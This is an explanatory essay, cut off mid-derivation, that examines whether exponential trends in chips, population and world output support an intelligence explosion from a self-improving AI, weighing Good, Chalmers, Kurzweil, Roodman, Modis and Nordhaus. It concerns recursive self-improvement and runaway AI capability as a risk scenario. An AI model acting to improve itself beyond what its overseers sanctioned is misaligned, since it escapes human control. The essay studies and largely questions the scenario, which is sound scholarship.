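# Exponential growth and the intelligence explosion: whether the evidence concerns single AI systems or aggregate progress

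## What is said to grow, and in what

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each better artificial intelligence (AI) system speeds up the work on the next, until machines are far more able than people. The British statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965. Supporters of the idea often point to exponential growth. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled many times, the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for generations, and each year's best AI model outscores the previous year's best.

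Nearly all of these curves describe aggregate progress, meaning either the total improvement across many systems, firms or technologies or the best value among them. Good had in mind the narrower case of a machine, or a line of machines, whose own work drives the improvement. Whether the curves are evidence about such a machine depends on what is growing, how the growth rate changes, and who or what supplies the effort behind the growth.

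### Good's argument and the gap in it

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, also cited as 1965, the volume's copyright year) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

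That conclusion goes further than the premises. Suppose that every machine can design a better one but that the gains halve each time. The first successor is 10% better than its designer, the next 5%, and the one after that 2.5%. Every machine in this endless series satisfies Good's premise, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the original. Whether an explosion occurs also depends on how much better each successor is and how long it takes to build. Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine might cost only about double a machine of ordinary ability, but that estimate applies only to the first step.

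The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise as the "proportionality thesis": within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) made this the central open question and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power a machine gains for the thinking power it uses to improve itself.

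Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, illustrated the question with the first man-made critical nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. He meant it as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, which split more atoms. Good's argument describes the same kind of loop with machines in place of neutrons, but such a loop does not always lead to growth. The outcome depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. The reaction grows if the factor is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In Chicago the factor was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

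The pile was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear with a delay, and its multiplication factor exceeded 1 only with those neutrons included. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, some 1,200 times as fast. The gain per round would have been the same, but each round would have been much shorter.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

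*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of the mathematics of self-improvement, starts from an equation common in recent models of the subject:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a positive constant. The exponent p sets how strongly capability speeds up further improvement. Doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^p. Solving the equation shows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, and this ratio determines the growth regime.

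| Exponent | Kind of growth | Successive doublings, if the first takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | linear | 1, 2, 4, 8 years |
| p = 0.5 | quadratic | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 years |
| p = 1 | exponential | 1, 1, 1, 1 years |
| p = 1.5 | hyperbolic | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 years; all of them within 3.4 years |
| p = 2 | hyperbolic | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 years; all of them within 2 years |

When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The doublings may continue forever, but the percentage growth rate falls. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant percentage rate and doubling time. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to do this. The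 claim is that a hyperbola might fit some long stretch of the curve before a limit intervenes.

The term "accelerating growth" makes these cases hard to tell apart. David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a growth rate usually means a percentage, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 4. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so it accelerates only in the absolute amount added each year.

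The distinction matters because exponential growth is often too slow to produce the explosion that the hypothesis describes. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, notes that advocates typically imagine machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. A thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. He contrasts this with a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18, so almost all of the rise comes at the very end. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the word "exponential". By one estimate he cites, productivity growth from technology in developed countries fell from about 0.75% a year to 0.25% in the 1970s. Growth at 0.25% a year is still exponential, but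 doubling takes about 277 years.

Exponential growth can still be harmful, since k can be large. With p at exactly 1, a doubling every five weeks gives a thousandfold rise in a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that a plain tenfold speed-up of AI research would fit a decade of progress into every year without changing the shape of the curve. An explosion is a stronger claim than a speed-up because it requires self-sustaining acceleration, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising while all outside inputs (human labour, computing power, money) stay fixed.

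Continuous equations also leave out the length of each round, which kept the Chicago pile slow. A model must be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this time the generation time. It proves that if rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, growth can outrun every exponential but cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain per round. To do that, the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to 2 years, while the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has no limit. Once rounds are included, growth that is faster than exponential but never hyperbolic is the default case rather than a mathematical curiosity.

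The shape of A's growth also depends on what A measures. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Intelligence in general has no agreed unit, so "exponential" and "linear" may describe the same history. True growth to infinity depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

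### A system, a lineage, a laboratory, a field

The equation does not specify what has the capability A. There are four possibilities, and evidence about one does not apply to another without further argument.

A single system is one AI model or agent, including its code and weights (the numbers set by training) but not the people or other systems that build it. It improves itself if it rewrites its own code, retrains its own weights, or changes its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions. A lineage is a sequence of systems in which each helps to build the next. Good mentions a machine that gradually improves itself, but the explosion he describes comes from a lineage, because he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

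A laboratory is a company or institute with its researchers, AI systems, computers and budget. It can produce better models year after year by hiring more people and buying more chips, even if none of its models has improved itself. The whole field, or the whole economy, also includes chipmakers, investors and what laboratories learn from one another. Most graphs of AI progress show progress at this level. A frontier curve, which shows the best result by any system at each date, usually joins points from different systems, often made by rival firms, and does not track the improvement of any single system.

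The levels differ in the length of their rounds as well as in their size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that a better scaffold can take seconds to design, while better pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. It puts a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, at decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at AI research. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold around an unchanged model might gain something, but it would probably soon run out of improvements. This is a problem for the single-system version of the hypothesis, because the levels with more room for improvement have longer rounds.

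An economy can also grow quickly without any single system in it doing so. Yudkowsky insists that the intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic speed-up, and he cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy in which computers run emulations of human brains. World output in that model doubles within months, yet no mind in it is smarter than a person. Yudkowsky also describes two extremes for AI itself. In his "local" case, one project improves its algorithms, shares the improvement with nobody, and pulls ahead of the others. In his "global" case, many AI systems trade code and discoveries so freely that their economy as a whole earns high returns on thinking, while no single part of it could take off by itself. A graph of total progress might look the same in both cases.

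### Moore's law

The best-known technology curve is Moore's law, named after the engineer Gordon Moore, who observed that the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip doubled regularly. The name now covers trends in operations per second, operations per dollar and storage per dollar, with doubling times that Yudkowsky puts at between one and three years. Ray Kurzweil and others have extrapolated such trends to machines beyond human ability. The trend in how fast a processor carries out successive steps broke down in 2004, while the trend in transistor density continued for longer.

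Moore's law describes growth across an industry. No chip has improved itself, and each generation came from engineers, factories and suppliers spread over many firms. There is some feedback, since nobody could lay out two billion transistors without earlier computers, but most of the progress came from people and capital. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued on schedule because the industry added enough labour and money to make up the difference.

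Yudkowsky reads Moore's law as a fact about chips and engineers together. In his reading, a difficulty curve describes the knowledge and equipment each new generation of chips requires, and Moore's law reflects how fast human engineers happened to meet those requirements. Faster engineers would have made faster progress, and if the number of engineers had stayed constant, progress would have fallen behind Moore's law.

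### Two histories with the same curve

The same capability curve can result from very different growth in research effort. Consider two imaginary histories, Steep and Gentle, in which AI capability doubles every year and the first doubling requires 100 researcher-years. In Steep, each doubling requires 3 times as much effort as the last (100, 300, 900 and 2,700 researcher-years). The research workforce also triples every year, from 100 people to 300 to 900, so each doubling still takes exactly one year. In Gentle, the effort per doubling and the workforce both grow by a factor of 1.5 each year, so the doublings require 100, 150, 225 and about 338 researcher-years.

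The histories all show the same exponential rise in capability, about a thousandfold in ten years, and diverge only when the supply of effort changes. The table gives the length in years of the first four doublings, on the simplifying assumption that effort stays constant within each doubling.

| Supply of effort | Steep | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as in the record | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
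| Frozen at the starting level | 1, 3, 9, 27 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 |
| Comes from the AI, in proportion to its capability | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 |

In both histories, growth was exponential because the workforce kept expanding. With a fixed workforce, growth would have slowed, because nothing else in either history would have kept it exponential.

Now suppose the AI does the research itself, and a system twice as capable supplies twice the effort. In Steep, each doubling needs three times as much research effort as the one before, but the AI supplies only twice as much, so the doubling takes 3/2 as long. Ten doublings take about 113 years, compared with ten years under hiring. In Gentle, each doubling needs one and a half times as much effort as the one before and the AI supplies twice as much, so the doubling takes three quarters as long. Ten doublings take less than 3.8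 years, and an infinite series of them would take 4 years in total.

The dividing line is a cost factor of 2, where each doubling of a system's capability takes twice as much work as the one before. A system that supplies its own effort speeds up if the factor is below 2 and slows down if it is above. In the notation of the growth equation, Steep has an exponent p of about 0.42 and Gentle one of about 1.42, although the recorded curve of each looks like p = 1. Economists express the same comparison as the returns to research effort, r, a ratio of growth rates that equals 1 on the dividing line. Solomonoff's 1985 model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells, resembles Gentle but assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, a cost factor of 1. In the model, AI researchers run on computers that double in speed after two years. The researchers then work twice as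 fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months, and the speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

So we cannot tell from the capability curve whether progress will stall or run away. To distinguish Steep from Gentle, we also need a record of the inputs. That record exists for Moore's law, where research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years and some 21 doublings, so each doubling required only about 14% more effort than the one before. Thorstad presents the eighteenfold figure as a sign of how quickly ideas become harder to find, and it does show that constant effort would not have sustained the trend. But a factor of 1.14 is far on the Gentle side of the line. Progress in chips did not run away because a chip with twice the transistors did not do twice the research. An argument from such figures to an intelligence explosion has to show that AI differs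 from chips in this respect.

Good input data would still leave some of the question open. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the relation between capability and progress continues beyond that range. For example, the cost factor in Gentle might rise from 1.5 to 3 after the sixth doubling. There might also be a minimum time per doubling. If that minimum were a month, Gentle would follow its original schedule for nine doublings, or about 3.7 years, and capability would then double once a month. Growth would be exponential again, at twelve times the old pace, until some other limit stopped it.

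## The case from long-run trends in technology and the economy

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that whenever a technology has reached its limits, a new one has taken over and growth has continued. He proposed this "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and built *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) around it. People who share his view treat aggregate growth as the evidence, so they don't need a detailed theory of how a machine would redesign itself. The trend in computing has continued through several complete changes of hardware, and they expect it to continue through the next one and carry computers past human ability.

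### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off as the method reaches its limits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. A new "paradigm", his word for a basic method of solving a problem, would then take over. He counted five paradigms in computing up to 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Three-dimensional circuits were his candidate for the sixth.

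Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers across the twentieth century, which shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but these points bend upwards. He estimates that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

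A chain of S-curves can produce an exponential. Suppose that every paradigm improves computing a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and then stops. If a new paradigm arrives every 20 years, computing doubles every two years on average. If one arrives every 40 years, the average doubling takes four years. The long-run growth rate therefore depends on how often new paradigms arrive, which can't be inferred from the curve within any one paradigm.

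Kurzweil attributes exponential growth to the whole succession of technologies, including their inventors, rather than to any single technology. By the same reasoning, an AI that could only refine its own paradigm would level off too, and it would have to invent the next paradigm to keep improving.

Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

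V = aW  and  dW/dt = bV

Together these make W grow in proportion to itself, which is the case p = 1 in the growth equation. To reproduce the upward bend in his chart, Kurzweil adds total spending on computing, N, which he assumes grows exponentially too:

dW/dt = bNV

The percentage growth rate now rises along with spending. (The final formula in his essay has an algebraic slip, but these equations do give the "double" exponential he describes.) If spending stays fixed, growth is merely exponential again, so the model has no self-sustaining acceleration. Kurzweil would answer that spending belongs to the loop, since better computers attract more money. That is reasonable for an economy, but it means the thing accelerating is the economy. The model also has no term for engineers. It attributes all new knowledge to computing power, and a chart of 49 machines cannot show how much came from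 the computers and how much from the growing number of people using them.

Kurzweil describes machines that improve themselves. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than a human and working a thousand times faster, who use their abilities to become more intelligent still. This repeats Good's argument, and the hardware chart supports only one of its premises, that computing will be cheap. Kurzweil calls adequate hardware necessary but not sufficient, and he expected much of the missing software to come from scanning the human brain.

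A recent version of the case relies on trends in AI itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that present trends in computing power and software efficiency would be enough to produce an intelligence explosion. They estimate that the research labour AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. At those rates, one year after first matching the whole human research workforce, AI would supply about 25 times as much research labour, without any trend speeding up. The result would be an enormous speed-up, but part of the 25-fold growth comes from people buying more chips. Evidence for this kind of explosion, which does not require self-sustaining acceleration, is therefore not evidence that an AI can keep improving itself once people stop buying more chips.

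### People, ideas and a hyperbola

Exponential growth is a conservative description of economic history. Over thousands of years, the world economy's percentage growth rate has risen as the economy has become larger, a pattern closer to hyperbolic growth.

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993. More people have more ideas, and any number of people can use the same idea at once. For most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep mainly let the land feed more people, who then had more ideas. If technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology, then population's percentage growth rate is also proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth with p equal to 2.

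Kremer applied the idea to population estimates going back a million years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied it to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are rough. Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so for most of the series output is little more than a population estimate multiplied by a constant. Robin Hanson, who studied output over similarly long periods in 2000, reads the record as a series of separate exponential eras.

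A smooth hyperbola cannot represent shocks such as the Black Death or the fall of Rome. Roodman therefore fitted an equation in which growth can speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks push output up and down. He then ran the fitted equation thousands of times to generate alternative histories. In one, the economy takes off before 3000 BCE, and in others it has still not done so by 5000 CE. Actual history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the median run reaches infinite output in 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, it does so in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the model puts the probability that output never goes to infinity at 1 in 10^69.

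Roodman shows that standard economics can produce this behaviour. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output per year. Over each generation, investment increases each stock by the economy's annual output at the start of that generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. The table extends his example by one generation and compares it with an economy whose technology never changes.

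| Generation | Yearly output if technology is fixed | Yearly output if investment also improves technology |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

With fixed technology, the economy doubles every generation. When investment also improves technology, output multiplies by 4, then by 9, then by 49. Growth does not accelerate this way in the economist Robert Solow's influential model, which assumes that technology improves at a constant rate no matter how much the economy invests in it. Roodman considers that assumption implausible because richer societies spend more on research.

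Roodman does not believe output will become infinite in 2047, and he identifies several problems with the model. When he fits it only to data up to 1700, the actual output of 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The next two data points, for 1870 and 1913, are also far above its predictions, while the four since 1990 are all low. If the model were right, its errors would scatter at random instead of forming runs like these. Its equations also assume that innovations arrive in infinitely small steps and spread instantly. Real innovations take time to adopt, and these delays rule out an actual infinity. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up, the modeled economy takes off and then collapses. The technical version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), concludes that the world economy tends over the long term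 towards instability, which could mean explosion or implosion.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

One hyperbolic forecast is old enough to check. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

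N is the number of people and t is the date. As t approaches 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the population goes to infinity. The margin of error was about five and a half years either way, and Roodman takes the choice of day as a joke. Crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle because they compete for food, but von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that humans become more productive as their numbers rise because they can communicate and cooperate. Kremer later described essentially the same loop.

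The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%. Because the exponent is close to 1, each doubling takes half the remaining time. The formula gives 2.8 billion people in 1960, 5.6 billion in 1993, 11 billion in 2010 and 22 billion in 2018.

The forecast held up for more than thirty years. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. Population and the forecast diverged around 2000, according to the online article *End of the world in 2026?*. The formula gave about 205 billion people for the start of 2026. As of October 2026, a month before the date when it predicts an infinite population, there are about 8.3 billion.

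Population growth stopped accelerating long before the forecast of total population failed. The formula implied growth of 1.7% a year in 1968 and 3% in 1994. Growth actually peaked at 2.1% in 1968, as Roodman points out, and by 2020 it had fallen by half. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, total population stayed on schedule for about 25 years after the growth rate began to fall. In 1990, the total alone would still have suggested that the theory was doing well.

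The feedback loop broke because more ideas no longer produced more people, though more people still produced more ideas. Parents in richer countries had fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this transition to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years, even though world output growth accelerated over 10,000 years. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a note from the same project, Davidson explains that the most plausible models have diminishing returns to the search for ideas. In those models, population has to grow exponentially to keep economic growth exponential, much as the Steep history needed a growing workforce. Growth can be faster than exponential only while extra output leads to extra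 people.

Recent economic growth has been slower than Roodman's curve predicts, the same warning sign that appeared for von Foerster's curve after 1968. Roodman's hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2047, implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year.

Supporters of the hyperbolic reading can accept all this and still have a good argument. If machines can do research, extra output can again produce extra researchers. An economy that doubles in size can build twice as many AI workers, and no demographic transition would slow their growth. This is why Davidson takes seriously the possibility that world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Roodman likewise names AI as the most plausible route to another economic explosion. On this argument, growth accelerated in the past when output and ideas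 fed each other, and AI would restore that loop. The simple extrapolation to 2047 has no similar answer, as far as I can see, because it ignores the broken link from output to researchers.

The argument does depend on how far AI can replace human researchers, and 12,000 years of output data contain no information about that.

### S-curves and the choice of data

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an endless exponential. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argues that every exponential curve in a real growth process is part of a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve. His chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) describes logistic growth as proportional to both the amount already reached and the amount left below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still 99% of its original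 value, and at half the ceiling it has fallen to 50%.

Modis calculates that the "knee" of the curve, the stage at which growth begins to look explosive, comes no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. A quantity at 13% of its ceiling can grow less than eightfold before it stops, so *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* puts the growth remaining after the knee at about one order of magnitude, which would leave no room for a runaway.

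Kurzweil's law already allows for S-curves, so the objection works only if the whole succession of paradigms has a ceiling and is close to it. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but he expects it to become relevant only in a couple of centuries. The 13% figure cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody can calculate a percentage of an unknown ceiling, and the early part of a logistic curve looks the same whether the ceiling is a hundred or a billion times higher. If computing had reached its knee in 2001, when Kurzweil's essay appeared, it would have used up its remaining tenfold growth by about 2011, even with a doubling every three years, the slow end of the range Yudkowsky gives for such trends. A ceiling could also lie well above human ability, in which case an intelligence explosion could run its course before reaching it.

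The choice of data is a separate problem. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines makes the trend clearer and reveals a cascade of S-curves. He also asked whether anyone thought a device from about 1901 had better price-performance than one from 2001. This is a good defence of the claim that computing has become vastly cheaper. It is weaker support for the claim that the doubling time has fallen from three years to one, which depends on where the points lie as well as on their general direction. It also doesn't justify using speed per dollar as a measure of intelligence.

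Lists of historical milestones depend even more on judgement. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis revisited his twenty-year-old forecasts of when major turning points would occur. An exponential trend would have produced new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His logistic trend puts the next at around 2033, possibly as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. But an advocate of the exponential trend could count the neural network breakthroughs of the 2010s as one of the missing milestones, and there is no agreed rule for deciding whether they qualify.

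### Nordhaus's tests

If aggregate growth is the evidence, then signs of weakness in aggregate growth count too. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs systematically in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which examines the idea that rapid progress in computing could tip the whole economy into ever faster growth. In an earlier version, *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth* (2017), he wrote that the key question is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs.

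If computers and software can replace ordinary labour and machinery in almost everything, cheap computing takes over a growing share of production and growth accelerates. If they cannot, the economy remains limited by whatever computers do not supply. A restaurant with unlimited free computing still needs food, a kitchen and, for now, cooks. Nordhaus worked out what economic statistics should look like if a singularity were approaching, and compared this with the actual data.

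| Expected sign of a singularity | Finding |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising by about 0.5% a year, so roughly a century away |
| Capital goods become rapidly cheaper | Prices were falling fairly slowly, apart from computers |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
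| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but more than a century away |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. His results seriously weaken the argument that the general trend of technology proves acceleration, because computing grew exponentially for decades while productivity growth slowed.

Nordhaus's tests are weaker evidence against an explosion that begins in one small industry. An AI sector that makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year would add 0.1 percentage points to economic growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Ordinary year-to-year variation could hide these increases. By the sixth year the sector would add more than 3 points, about as much as the rest of the world economy, so national statistics would reveal the process only when it was well advanced. Nordhaus's data also come from before AI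 systems could do much research, so they cannot show what happens once AI systems can. The tests are still useful for checking claims that the whole economy is already accelerating.

### From an economy to a machine

World output in Roodman's series rose about 46,000-fold, while the human brain stayed much the same. The growth came from more people, better tools and a larger stock of shared ideas. This shows that a population's economic growth can accelerate without any of its members becoming more intelligent. The record contains no example of a thinker that made itself more intelligent and then used that gain to improve its intelligence again.

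An advocate who applies this history to a self-improving AI would have to measure both halves of the feedback loop: how much additional research a better AI can do, and how much that research improves the AI. Strong evidence for only one half is not enough, because von Foerster's forecast failed when one half of its loop stopped working while the other continued. The advocate would also have to separate the AI's contribution from that of extra researchers, chips and money, which Kurzweil's chart does not do. Finally, they would have to track the growth rate as well as the level, since world population stayed close to the forecast for decades after its growth had begun to slow.

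It also matters how much of the economy the feedback loop involves. If a better AI can improve its successor only after the wider economy has built more chip factories and power stations, the result might be the rapid economic growth that Davidson considers, spread over many firms and machines. Good's machine requires a much shorter loop, in which its own research is enough to produce the next improvement. Evidence for the shorter loop has to come from AI systems and the work they do on themselves, because we cannot tell the two loops apart from the history of the world economy.

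## The case for a single system that improves itself

The best-known arguments for Good's shorter loop predate any AI that could do much research. David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky all argued that a machine able to design machines could keep improving, and they needed evidence that a better designer makes a correspondingly better successor. No machine had yet designed its own successor, so Chalmers cited a human inventor, Bostrom cited the record of the computer industry, and Yudkowsky cited the evolution of the human brain.

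### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into numbered premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

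1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks the last step might take only years.

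He supports premise 2 by arguing that new computational products soon become obsolete because people find ways to improve on them. This argument applies only to what he calls extendible methods. Copying a human brain in software is not obviously one, since a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent brain. A learning algorithm probably is one, because its designers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. His evidence comes from the whole computer industry, which is reasonable for this premise because humans would still do much of the work of getting from AI to AI+.

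In premise 3, AI systems design their successors. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and suppose AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as AI₀. AI₁ then builds AI₂, which is at least δ times as intelligent as AI₁, and so on. If δ is 1.1, the 49th generation after AI₁ is more than a hundred times as intelligent as AI₁. The chain continues only if a system δ times as intelligent as its creator can design systems δ times as intelligent as any its creator could have designed. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He accepts that it may not hold for every possible system or without limit. It only has to hold for one class of machines, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

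The thesis implies nothing about how long this takes, so Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. In his most extreme example, each generation needs two years of subjective work to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. As in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many rounds then fit into four years. This short timescale comes almost entirely from the doubling of speed. Without it, 49 rounds of two years each would take 98 years. Chalmers bases the regular doublings on the history of computer chips, so the explosive timing in his example depends on an industry trend, even though the proportionality thesis is about individual designers.

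Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying ability G, meaning that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. It also requires a second ability H that people care about and that rises with G, at least eventually. For example, G might be programming ability and H scientific reasoning. This version avoids the dispute over whether "general intelligence" is a real quantity, but it can also fail if programming ability explodes and scientific reasoning does not improve. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and considers it an open question how closely such abilities are correlated.

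### The Turing example

Chalmers considers diminishing returns, such as gains that halve with every generation, the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replies that a 10% increase in intelligence-related abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that yield a gain of much more than 10%. As evidence, he argues that the gap in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average human would design nothing of importance.

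Thorstad calls this the observational argument and objects that it relies on a single observation. Nobody denies that returns were once high, but Premise 3 requires them to stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. The example comes from the start of the field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries or run short of resources. On the available evidence, this objection seems correct to me, though it doesn't show that returns will fall. Going from one observation to 49 generations is an extrapolation, and Chalmers offers no second observation to indicate whether returns are rising or falling.

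Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. Chalmers can answer that his second version of the argument replaces intelligence with any suitable ability, so the example could be about design ability alone. But then the example has to show that a small difference in the designers' ability led to a large difference in the design ability of what they designed. Early computers had no obvious ability to design anything. It is also unclear why the gap between Turing and an average person should count as small, since people usually consider Turing an exceptional designer because of what he designed.

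This objection is more serious than the one about a single observation, because it means the Turing example does not test the proportionality thesis at all. The example involves one human designer and one round of design, and the product could not carry out the next round. The thesis may still be true.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) tries to describe the growth rate more precisely. Its fourth chapter starts from this equation:

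rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. If each extra unit takes 10 researcher-years and 20 researchers are working, intelligence rises by two units a year.

The equation by itself doesn't predict anything. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a post on an online forum, argues that Bostrom defines optimization power only through the other two quantities, so the equation is true whatever happens. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* defines it more independently, as a mind's ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Almost every random arrangement of a car's parts is useless for travel, so an engineer who reliably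 produces a working car has a lot of this power. No historical data series measures it, so people who want to apply Bostrom's equation have to count researchers or money instead.

The predictions come from assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change. Let I be the system's intelligence, and choose units in which the system contributes I units of effort to its own improvement. The outside world contributes a constant amount c. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance equals 1/I, so the system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. This gives:

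dI/dt = (c + I) / (1/I) = I(c + I)

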